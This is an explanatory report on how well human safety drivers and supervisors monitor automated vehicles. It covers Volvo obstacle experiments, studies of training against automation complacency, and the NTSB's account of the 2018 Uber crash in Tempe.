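The researchers explain the delay using predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and acts to correct any mismatch. As a car approaches an obstacle, someone driving manually responds when the obstacle grows larger in view faster than expected. A driver who expects the car to brake or steer lets it grow for longer, and may have no room left to avoid it by the time it is clear that the car will do neither. This does not explain why 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers did not crash. The researchers suggest that those drivers had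 kept predicting the movements of the car ahead, while those who crashed had followed the drive only in a general way, but they did not measure this.

The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the video because participants gave them after the event. A person who has just hit an obstacle may claim to have trusted the car because that is the easiest way to explain why they did nothing. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore report that trust was associated with crashing but do not claim that it caused the crashes. The times of the drivers' movements come from the video and do not depend on memory, although one person coded all of it.

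### What instructions and reminders left unchanged

Training people to keep their eyes on the road would not have prevented most of these crashes, because the drivers were already looking at the road before they crashed. Explaining the system's limits was not enough either. The published counts give separate results for 45 of the 60 people who had classroom training, and 12 of them (27 per cent) crashed. These people had been told that the car might not handle an object in its lane, but they then watched it drive faultlessly for half an hour, and many seem to have trusted what they saw more than what they had been told.

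The instruction to intervene "whenever needed" also left drivers to judge when intervention was needed. A stricter rule might work better, though the experiments did not test one. For example, drivers could be told to put both hands on the wheel and slow down as soon as something unexplained appears ahead, whatever they expect the car to do. Most participants had enough time to do this between their first surprise and the lead car's change of lane.

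*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) identified three warning signs of a crash in the half hour before the obstacle appeared: looking at the road ahead relatively little, staring too narrowly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. The first applied to 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed. Just before the obstacle came into view at the crest, drivers who went on to crash had their eyes on the road about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the others. A company could therefore use slow responses to reminders to identify drivers who need a supervisor's attention. But drivers may have looked away because they already trusted the car, in which case making them look up would not have changed what they expected it to do.

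Every participant in these two experiments was subject to the attention reminders, so the results cannot show how many would have crashed without reminders. The results do show that a driver can satisfy a system that checks gaze and hand position and still not be ready to act. A camera-based alert that responds only to gaze direction would not have sounded in the final two seconds.

Hands-on-wheel requirements may help more with other kinds of failure. In *Strategies to assist drivers in remaining attentive while under partially automated driving*, Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) required only drivers who had ignored visual reminders to hold the wheel, and more of those drivers then intervened successfully when the car drifted out of its lane. A driver holding the wheel may resist a wrong steering movement by reflex, but has to decide to steer around an obstacle that the car has not detected.

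### The same obstacle with a different role

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars later repeated the event with drivers who had different responsibilities. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports an experiment in which 48 people followed a lead car for 30 minutes before it swerved to reveal an inflatable car. Fifteen used adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and following distance but not steering. The other 33 rode in a car that seemed to drive itself but was again operated by a hidden driver, and they were free to use a phone or tablet. This group received a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, and had to press two buttons on the steering wheel to regain control.

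| What the driver was doing | Warning before the obstacle | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising while the car steered and controlled its speed | None | 21 of 76 |
| Steering, with adaptive cruise control | None | 0 of 15 |
| Free to do other things, then driving manually | Takeover request at 9 seconds | 0 of 17 |
| Free to do other things, then driving manually | Takeover request at 18 seconds | 0 of 16 |

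Only 6 of the 17 drivers with the late request had noticed the obstacle before the lead car moved, yet all 17 avoided it and said they had understood that they had to act. They had seen less of the obstacle than many drivers who crashed in the earlier experiments, but they knew they were driving. On average, they started steering 2.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 2.8 seconds for the cruise-control group and 3.2 seconds for those with the early request.

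The takeover request both alerted the drivers and returned control to them, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The cruise-control group is more informative because they received no warning. All 15 noticed the obstacle before the lead car moved and understood that they had to avoid it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who are already steering have no reason to expect the car to steer around an obstacle. Although the group is small, the result is unlikely to be luck. Eight of the 30 supervisors who met the inflatable car in the earlier experiments crashed. At that rate, all 15 cruise-control drivers would have avoided a crash only about one time in a hundred.

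The requests worked partly because they came before the danger was visible. Drivers took between four and five seconds on average to switch the automation off. Three people in the 18-second group needed ten seconds or more, two of them because they didn't press the buttons properly the first time. The researchers think these three would probably have responded too late or even crashed with only nine seconds' notice.

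In another experiment, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, had 17 people drive through a simulated roadworks zone three times, once after manual driving, once after four and a half minutes of automation and once after 14 minutes. They could play a game on a tablet while the automation was on. Five or six seconds before the lead car moved aside to reveal the cones, their own car asked them to take over. Nobody hit a cone, and they drove through the zone much as they did after manual driving. Everyone switched off the automation at the first attempt after the shorter period, but four people needed more than one attempt after the longer one. Repetition made the roadworks less of a surprise than the obstacle in the other experiments, so this is weaker evidence that a request alone is enough.

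Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, concludes that designers should treat assisted and automated systems separately, because something that is unsafe in one may be safe in the other. She also found that for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over, drivers looked at the road ahead less than they did in manual driving.

Safety drivers have the same role as the people who crashed. The car steers, and it cannot prompt the driver to intervene if it has not detected the hazard. In the later experiments, the researchers could time this prompt because they knew where the obstacle was. Letting a safety driver steer would make the role clearer, but the company would no longer be testing the car's own steering.

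### How far the result applies to safety drivers

Each participant in the original experiments met only one obstacle, so the results don't show whether the drivers who crashed would have crashed again. A single collision may correct a driver's expectations better than a classroom lesson. The 28 per cent crash rate comes from one difficult event that the researchers designed to exploit a known weakness of driver assistance, so it is not an estimate of how often supervisors miss hazards on public roads.

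The participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving or as test drivers. This makes the results less applicable to professional safety drivers, who have more training and practice and whose job is to expect faults. Employees of a car manufacturer may also trust its cars more than other people would. These data can't be used to check either possibility, and the experiments had no comparison group of professionals.

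Driving on a test track may have made participants less careful. There was no other traffic, they knew they were in a study, and they could reasonably have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. Some drivers might also have run over the garbage bag deliberately. But drivers hit the inflatable car at almost the same rate as the bag, and everyone in the later experiment avoided the car on the same kind of track, with researchers in the back seat. The artificial setting therefore cannot fully explain the crashes.

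The researchers' instructions stressed the system's limits, but the way it drove made it seem very capable. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers would trust a car less, and steer more often, if it kept its lane less precisely. The Volvo results are therefore most relevant to the later stages of a test programme, while the MIT study of Tesla drivers is better evidence about the early stages.

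## Experiments that tried to train people to monitor automation better

The Volvo researchers explained the car's limits to every participant, and more than a quarter still drove into the obstacle. Besides explaining limits, training can let people experience failures, give them a routine for looking around, tell them which signals they missed, or teach them how their own attention lapses. Researchers have studied all of these, but mostly in students and private drivers. In *Challenges for automated vehicle driver training*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues searched three databases in October 2019 and found only ten articles on training people to drive automated vehicles, which led them to 16 more. They found so many articles on ordinary driver training that they narrowed the selection to 68.

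Some of these experiments test what trainees know about the automation, and others test how much they trust it or how well they take control when asked. Above all, a safety driver has to keep noticing rare failures for hours, and better knowledge, trust or takeover skill does not guarantee that.

### Teaching the system's limits

People who know where a system fails should know when to watch it more closely and when to leave it off. In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) at the University of Southampton tested whether training helps drivers know when to leave it off. Their simulated car could drive itself on some roads, needed some monitoring on others and was unsafe to use on the rest. Fifteen drivers had no training, 15 read an owner's manual, and 15 took an online course. Drivers on the course watched 20 video clips of everyday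 roads, judged after each whether the automation would cope, and were told the correct answer. They were also taught an acronym for the steps for switching the system on.

All 45 then drove five scenarios in a simulator, some safe for automation and some not. Both trained groups made better decisions about switching the automation on than the untrained group. The course group's decisions were no better than the manual group's, but the course group found them easier to make, felt less time pressure and understood more fully when the system could be used.

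So people can learn a system's limits and apply them, at least when they know they have to make a decision. They don't get that cue when the system fails in the middle of a drive. Safety drivers also have less use for the skill than private owners because they follow a test plan.

*Driver Training Research and Guidelines for Automated Vehicle Technology* (Manser, Noble and colleagues, 2019) examined how training affected behaviour during the drive. Forty people sat in a parked Tesla Model S and either read the relevant part of its manual or worked through an interactive lesson on the same material. They then drove six laps of a closed road in Virginia, using the automation for three of them. The interactive-lesson group was better at naming the sensors the lane-keeping system needs, but the two groups did not differ in how long they looked away from the road or how much they trusted the car.

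Neither method taught the limits well. After training, only four of the 40 people could identify every situation in which the adaptive cruise control might not work as expected, and after the drive only two could. For lane keeping, only one person could each time. The scoring was strict, since one wrong choice made the whole answer wrong, but the drive did not improve people's knowledge. It did make them feel better informed, as their average agreement that they were familiar with vehicle automation rose from 3.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale. If a company asks new drivers whether they understand the system, their answers may therefore mostly reflect how long they have been driving it.

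The track experiment had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether either method was better than nothing. Manser and colleagues had one in a separate simulator experiment, in which 30 people aged 55 or over watched videos, had a demonstration from an instructor or received no training. Neither kind of training improved how well they followed the car ahead. Untrained men spent 35 per cent of the time looking at the touchscreen that controlled the automation, compared with 9 per cent after the videos and 14 per cent after the demonstration. However, the differences between training groups were not statistically significant in follow-up tests, and the published statistics imply that the analysis included only 15 people. Manser and colleagues conclude that any training improves trust and performance compared with none, which is more than their driving data support.

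### Letting trainees experience failures

People can easily discount a warning that automation may fail once the automation has run faultlessly for an hour. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing failures during training is more effective than hearing about them. Engineering students in Berlin supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the system's state themselves, but each reading took a mouse click and disappeared after ten seconds.

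The students spent the first day learning to find and fix faults by hand. On the second, they practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. It missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid caught the first nine faults and missed the tenth.

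Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent (two of 11) of those who had already seen the aid miss faults. The second group had also checked the system about a third more often while the aid was silent. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups did about equally well, with 18 and 22 per cent overlooking it, because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first failure. On the road, a first failure could cause a fatal crash, so there is a strong case for staging a failure in training.

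The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. At the end of the session the aid detected a fault but diagnosed it wrongly, and 74 per cent of the students accepted the diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from their laboratory, Bahner and colleagues report, students who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check the system more often when the aid was silent. Safety drivers who have practised only with a car that brakes for no reason may therefore be no quicker to notice one that fails to brake for a pedestrian. They probably need to practise with each kind of failure separately.

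Debriefing may have contributed to the result. The students wrote down every fault they noticed during practice, and after each 20-minute block an experimenter told them how they had done. The experiment cannot show whether a failure that nobody points out would have the same effect.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, used a similar task to test how long the effect lasts. They divided 88 students into four groups of 22. In two groups, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one at the end.

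| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing the aid fail once early on cut the error rate by about three-quarters. In the two-hour groups, it also made people check more of the relevant readings (97 per cent compared with 92), and this difference lasted for the whole session. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and partly recovered over the next ten correct diagnoses, but never reached the level of those who had not seen it fail. The two people who made the error despite the early failure were both in the two-hour group. That could easily be chance, but it would also be expected if the effect slowly wears off.

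Two hours is short compared with the weeks of shifts that typically passed between takeover requests in Waymo's test vehicles in 2018. None of these laboratory results show whether a failure staged in a driver's first week still affects their monitoring in the sixth month. If it does not, drivers would need regular refreshers.

Staged failures made the Berlin students trust the aid less, as Bainbridge had warned. But these students took no longer than the others to check a diagnosis, so their lower trust did little harm. Staging failures only in a simulator or on a test track would also leave the system's record on the road unchanged.

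### A routine for looking around

Drivers can also learn a fixed order of checks, so that they look around even when they don't suspect a problem. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) describe a routine they developed at the University of Nottingham, modelled partly on airline checklists and called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". Drivers check themselves, the mirrors, the blind spot and any hazards, then assess their position and the road, and only then take the controls.

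The experiment tested 24 drivers in a simulator. Some took a narrated, interactive course that taught the routine and explained the driver's responsibilities, while the others read a manual based on a real car's. The simulated car was a Level 3 system, so drivers could do other things during ten minutes of automated driving. They then received 60 seconds' notice to take over.

| | CHAT course | Manual |
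|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks, from the start of automation through the handover | 47 | 16.8 |
| Time before first looking at the road after the notice | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time before putting the other task aside | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Drivers who noticed a car following too closely | 10 of 11 | 3 |

These are some of the largest effects in the training literature, but the test closely matched the training. The course taught people to check their mirrors, and the experimenters counted mirror checks and placed the hazard where a mirror would show it. Drivers who had taken the course handled the car no better after the takeover. The manual also covered less about the driver's role than the course did, so the routine may not explain all of the difference.

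For safety drivers, the extra mirror checks during automated driving matter more than the handover routine. The routine requires a minute's notice, and a prototype can't warn the driver about a fault it hasn't detected. Regular checks would help people like the Linköping shuttle operators, who often failed to look behind them. They would help the Volvo drivers less, because those drivers had already seen the obstacle they crashed into.

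The course also kept drivers' trust in the automation unchanged after one uneventful drive, whereas trust rose among drivers who had read the manual. Shaw and colleagues tested everyone in a single visit and left it to later studies to find out whether the habit lasts.

### Feedback on missed signals

Monitoring gives people little natural feedback. A safety driver who overlooks a hazard that the car then handles will probably never know. Vigilance researchers have long tried to correct this by telling people how accurate their responses have been, a method called "knowledge of results". Szalma, Hancock and colleagues (2006), in *Training for vigilance*, describe it as the traditional method of vigilance training. They compared feedback on correct detections, on false alarms, on misses and on all three.

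Feedback counts as training only if it leaves people better at the task after it stops. *The Effects Of Feedback In Vigilance Training On Performance, Workload, Stress* reports such a result for a task soldiers perform, scanning their surroundings for improvised bombs. The group that received feedback detected signals better than the group that did not, and the advantage persisted beyond the training phase. This result is closer to what a safety driver needs than the results of most driver courses, because the experiment measured vigilance itself.

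How feedback works is less clear. It may teach people what a signal looks like and how often to expect one, or it may just make them try harder. Diaz and Hancock set up separate informational and motivational feedback conditions in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* because earlier research had not settled the question. If the benefit is mainly motivational, it could fade on a long shift when nobody comments on the driver's performance. If it is informational, it should last longer but apply mainly to the signals people practised with.

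Some evidence suggests that vigilance training carries over poorly from one kind of task to another. Szalma (1997), in a master's thesis, contrasts a 1994 experiment by Becker, Warm and Dember with an early and influential view that such training is general. Some vigilance tasks let people compare two things that are both in view, while others require them to judge what they see against a standard held in memory. Feedback training on the comparison task did not improve performance on the memory task, and training on the memory task helped only weakly with the comparison task.

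Safety drivers can compare the car's position with a lane marking they can see, but to notice that the car is braking late, they have to remember how it usually brakes. Practice at spotting cars that stick out into the lane, as in Greenlee's experiments, might therefore do little to help a driver recognise late braking.

Giving feedback is also harder on real drives than in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows when every signal occurred. Engineers can replay a takeover and estimate whether it was necessary, so a company can easily tell drivers about their false alarms, but it has no comparable list of the hazards they missed. Feedback on false alarms alone could make drivers more reluctant to intervene. If trainers staged failures, they would know when each one occurred and could score the driver's response. Combining staged failures with feedback seems more promising than using either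 alone, although the Berlin experiments did not test them separately.

### Knowing one's own lapses

Safety courses often teach people that fatigue and distraction will affect them too, hoping they will put the phone away or ask for a break. This approach has less evidence behind it than the others. The most relevant study observed highly trained monitors but did not try to improve their performance.

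Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, watched 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours' flying experience, at work in a full-motion simulator. Airlines assign one pilot to fly and the other to monitor, and part of the monitoring pilot's job is to announce when the aircraft is approaching or leaving an assigned altitude. The pilots knew this procedure well and had an experimenter sitting behind them, but they still missed 35 of 142 announcements, or 25 per cent. Only one pilot made all nine of their announcements.

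Performance did not decline over the flight segments, which lasted about 16 minutes each. Pilots made 82 per cent of the announcements that were due when they were just monitoring, but only 42 per cent when they had another duty, such as talking to air traffic control. However, they also daydreamed more when they were just monitoring. About every two minutes, the experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about, and pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 43 per cent of the time when they had no other duty, compared with 10 per cent when they had one.

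Merely being assigned to monitor seemed to make pilots' minds wander more. Their minds were off the flight in 41 per cent of the checks when they were monitoring and 21 per cent when they were officially flying, even though the autopilot did the same work and they were in effect watching it in both roles. The Volvo findings were somewhat similar, since people responsible for steering responded better than those who supervised, but they concerned emergency responses rather than stray thoughts.

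Pilots had some control over when their minds wandered. On the approach to the airport, 84 per cent of their stray thoughts came in the gaps between altitude assignments and did no visible harm. During the earlier descent, the announcements pilots had to make came close together. Pilots who reported stray thoughts there had made 68 per cent of the preceding announcements, compared with 91 per cent for those who were concentrating.

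Casner and Schooler suggest that people might learn to confine daydreaming to safe moments, perhaps with methods like those used in fatigue management. They also propose teaching pilots how badly people do two things at once, and mention a study in which intensive meditation improved sustained attention, though they consider that less practical. They tested none of these ideas. Confining daydreaming to safe moments would be difficult in a car, because a safety driver doesn't know when the next hazard will appear, whereas a pilot knows when the next altitude is due. The work schedule would have to provide the safe moments, for example by having a second crew member take over the watch.

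### Why practice alone does not cure complacency

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also wrote that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which leads people to follow a decision aid's wrong advice or to do nothing because the aid has raised no alarm.

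Other evidence supports their view of practice. Before developing CHAT, the Nottingham researchers had people commute in a simulated Level 3 car for a week. Shaw and colleagues report that over the week the drivers got better at controlling the car after a takeover, but put less effort into finding out what was happening around them before taking over. Casner and Schooler offer a possible explanation for complacency in experts. The pilots' minds wandered from the beginning of a segment, perhaps because they had learned from long experience that their attention was seldom needed.

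The review's claim that training cannot prevent this error is harder to reconcile with the Berlin results. Manzey worked on both experiments, and in one of them a single early failure reduced the share of people who accepted wrong advice from 20 to 5 per cent. The claim is right if "prevent" means eliminate, because some people made the error even after experiencing a failure, but training still makes a difference. Failures during practice give people a reason to check the automation, whereas they gain more reasons to trust it if it always works.

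In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, eleven people accepted the final wrong diagnosis. Five of them had already called up all the information they needed to reject it, so more thorough checking would not have helped them. Four of these five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automation for a person's attention. The Berlin students had two such tasks, recording a reading every minute and clicking on an icon that appeared at unpredictable times. Experiencing failures therefore helped them under the conditions in which complacency would be expected. A safety driver who also logs data works under similar conditions. One who only watches has fewer distractions, but the Volvo drivers who crashed also had fewer distractions.

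### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments tested paid safety drivers, and none lasted for a full shift.

| Study | Participants | Time of test | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merriman and colleagues, simulator | 45 drivers | After the training | Decisions to switch automation on, workload, trust, knowledge |
| Manser and colleagues, test track | 40 drivers | Same two-hour visit | Knowledge, trust, glances |
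| Bahner and colleagues | 23 students | Same day, over 100 minutes | Checking, missed faults, wrong advice accepted |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 students | Same session, up to two hours | Trust, checking, wrong advice accepted |
| Shaw and colleagues | 24 drivers | Same visit | Glances, one hazard, takeover, trust |
| Casner and Schooler | 16 airline pilots | No training given | Announcements made, stray thoughts |

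The experiment by Bahner and colleagues is the closest to a safety driver's task because people had to notice that an automated system had failed without warning during a long watch. But its main result comes from two failures and fewer than two dozen students at a computer. The experiments on driver courses used more realistic tasks, but mostly measured what people knew, where they looked or how they handled a scheduled takeover.

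A better trial would need many more people, because the obstacle can surprise each driver only once. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 135 trained and 135 untrained drivers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a course had halved the 28 per cent crash rate in the Volvo experiments. Testing again after six months would require either another surprise or another 270 people. Companies with large test fleets could collect the data more gradually by staging failures over many shifts, if they could do so safely.

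### Selecting people instead of training them

If some people are naturally better monitors, a company might gain more from selecting drivers for that ability than from training them. Casner and Schooler cite a study in which people with greater working memory capacity, the ability to hold and use information over short periods, were better at keeping their minds on demanding activities. But the study followed people in daily life and did not test whether they would notice a failing machine.

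Airlines had selected, trained and repeatedly tested the pilots, who still missed a quarter of the announcements. They averaged 2.4 misses each, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so some did considerably better than others. With only about nine announcements per pilot, though, much of that variation could be luck. UC Santa Barbara, where Schooler works, said in a press release that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers, however careful the selection or training. The experiment didn't test selection or training, and the published paper leaves open the possibility that either could help.

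Selecting by age would not be straightforward either, because each age group did better on some measures in the track experiment by Manser and colleagues. Drivers aged 55 to 75 were better than those aged 18 to 25 at identifying when the automation was suitable, but they took longer glances away from the road when they had no other task. When drivers had another task, the younger ones looked away for longer with the automation on than with it off, and the older ones did not.

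An employer would probably learn more from a trial of the work itself than from an applicant's age or a memory test. It could give applicants a half-hour drive on a closed track and see who responds slowly to attention reminders, since slow responses were one of the warning signs of a crash in the Volvo experiments. But the Volvo researchers recorded those responses and the crash on the same day, so a slow response might reflect a bad night's sleep or trust in that particular car. Before rejecting applicants for slow responses, an employer would need to repeat the test on another day and check that the same people did badly.

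## Uber's trained safety driver and the Tempe crash

Uber trained its safety drivers for three weeks, far longer than any course in these experiments, and had them practise with pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these drivers was looking down as her test vehicle approached Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was crossing a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle hit and killed Herzberg.

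The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, investigates the causes of transport accidents and recommends changes. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes in unusual detail how Uber trained and supervised the safety driver and what she did in the minutes before the Tempe crash.

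### Three weeks of training

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, joined Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that developed its automated vehicles, in June 2017. Trainees normally spent the first week learning company policies and getting used to the vehicle. In the second week, they practised handling the car and dealing with aggressive drivers and jaywalkers, both on public roads and on a closed course where motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians. They also learned how to operate the automated driving system and what its limits were, and had to pass a written test and a driving test. In the last stage, a mentor rode with them on the routes where they would work and decided whether they were ready.

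Uber required its operators to keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal whenever the car drove itself. The company told the NTSB that it designed this rule to promote vigilance and speed up takeovers. But the posture does not control where a driver looks, and in the Volvo experiments even requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no detectable difference to the number of crashes.

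Vasquez had plenty of practice. She had supervised the car in autonomous mode for 152 hours, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, a background document for the investigation. She had completed the 11.2-mile test loop in Tempe 73 times in that mode. She had also received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, but Uber based it on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, so it is weak evidence that she had been watching the road.

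Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* examined Uber's material for operators and found the circumstances in which they should intervene "somewhat unclear". The operations report lists many reasons to take over, including a car that runs a red light, strays into another lane or makes any unsafe manoeuvre. Yet the main NTSB report notes that in an emergency, Uber expected operators to step in only if a collision was truly imminent, and not because the software had misjudged something. An operator who followed that rule would have had to wait until the danger was unmistakable, much as the Volvo drivers who crashed had done.

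### Working alone

When Vasquez began training, Uber put two people in each test vehicle. One sat in the driver's seat and watched the road, while the other sat beside them with a laptop and recorded anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made it quicker to record events. This let the company run more vehicles. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October. In November, Uber also stopped carrying passengers in its test vehicles, so there was normally nobody else in the car to see what the driver was doing.

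The NTSB concluded that this change removed a safeguard. A second operator could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. The remaining operator also had more to do and had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings. The Tempe site had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. Uber said that managers made random checks, but it could not document how often, and it acknowledged that they usually checked only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. Its disciplinary policy made dismissal the penalty for handling a phone while operating a test vehicle, but Uber dismissed only nine of them and retrained the other nine.

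The true number of violations was probably higher, because managers mostly looked for them when they already had a reason to. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez before the crash. No colleague had reported her, but she had been working alone in the car since October.

Uber's control of working hours was also loose. Operators could drive for up to ten hours between rest periods and had to take a break only after four and a half hours at the wheel. Uber's only fatigue policy was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined. The NTSB nevertheless ruled out fatigue as a factor in the crash, based on interviews, phone records and witness accounts.

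Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed senior executives to warn that some backup drivers lacked proper training and that others kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes (Efrati, *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*). He complained that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" (Fortune, 2018). He proposed putting a second person back in each vehicle (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

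Leftlane News also reports Miller's claim that accidents happened nearly every other day. The NTSB counted far fewer, with 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. But the NTSB counted only vehicles in autonomous mode, and Uber's operators also drove manually, so the two figures may not cover the same events.

### The drive

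Vasquez started her shift at 7:30 p.m. About 15 minutes before driving off, she took a phone out of her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet. Records from a streaming service show that her account played a television programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole drive. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The phone in the console was outside the camera's view, but the camera recorded where she looked.

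The car was on public roads for 39 minutes before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the console for 34 per cent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap of the route, on the section of road where the crash later happened.

About 19 minutes before the crash, a sound warned Vasquez that the ADS was about to switch off. She took control three seconds later, recorded the event on the tablet and switched the system back on after ten seconds. Such reminders may have helped to keep the Tesla drivers in the MIT study vigilant, but this one had no lasting effect on Vasquez, who looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, seven of them for at least three seconds. An automatic warning may even reassure drivers that the car will alert them when they need to take over,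 although one drive is not enough to show whether that happened here.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
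| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object, with no predicted collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, still with no predicted collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; the software identifies an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
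| About 1 | Braking still held back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | ADS switches off | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

The software detected Herzberg more than four seconds before it identified an emergency, but it could not predict where she was going. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Its designers had also not built it to anticipate that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

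The delay in the final second was deliberate. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that if avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take control if the danger was real, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. If moderate braking could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. When the alert sounded in Tempe, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

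### What an attentive driver could have done

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. When the radar first detected her, the car was still coming out of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from where it hit her, as she entered the lane to its left. The NTSB calculated that a driver braking as hard as possible would have stopped in time by starting within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight, or within 3.5 seconds of the radar's first detection.

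This estimate leaves some margin. At 44 mph, with the braking rate police measured on that road, the car would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Without braking, it would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, so the driver could have started braking almost a second later than the NTSB allowed. Even slowing down without stopping would have given Herzberg more time to get clear.

How visible Herzberg was is more open to dispute. She appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators visited the site at the same time of night and found it considerably brighter than it looks in the video. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and taking part in a visibility test, so the result is weak evidence of how soon an unsuspecting driver would notice someone.

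The NTSB estimated how much time was available, but even a supervisor who is watching may not use that time. Most of the Volvo drivers who crashed had seen the obstacle in good time but expected the car to act. An Uber operator who saw Herzberg could have made the same mistake, especially after being told to leave classification errors to the software. Looking at the road would have given Vasquez a good chance of preventing the crash, but not a guarantee.

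The car's original safety equipment might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Volvo had fitted the car with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's engineers had set both to switch off whenever the ADS was on. They did this because Volvo's radars and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the braking system could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. With no action by the driver, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

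Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found on a closed course that the same model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. The warning alone might not have been enough, since Vasquez had taken three seconds to respond to the alert earlier in the drive. She faced no hazard then, though, and may have felt no need to hurry.

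### A phone in the console before the drive began

The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge of the ADS as a cause of the crash. Vasquez had learned about its limits and practised looking out for jaywalkers, and she and other operators told investigators that they regularly encountered jaywalkers. She also knew the rule on phone use, which her trainers had covered in the first week and which was on a poster next to the drivers' lounge. But she was looking at the console, so this knowledge could not help her see the pedestrian.

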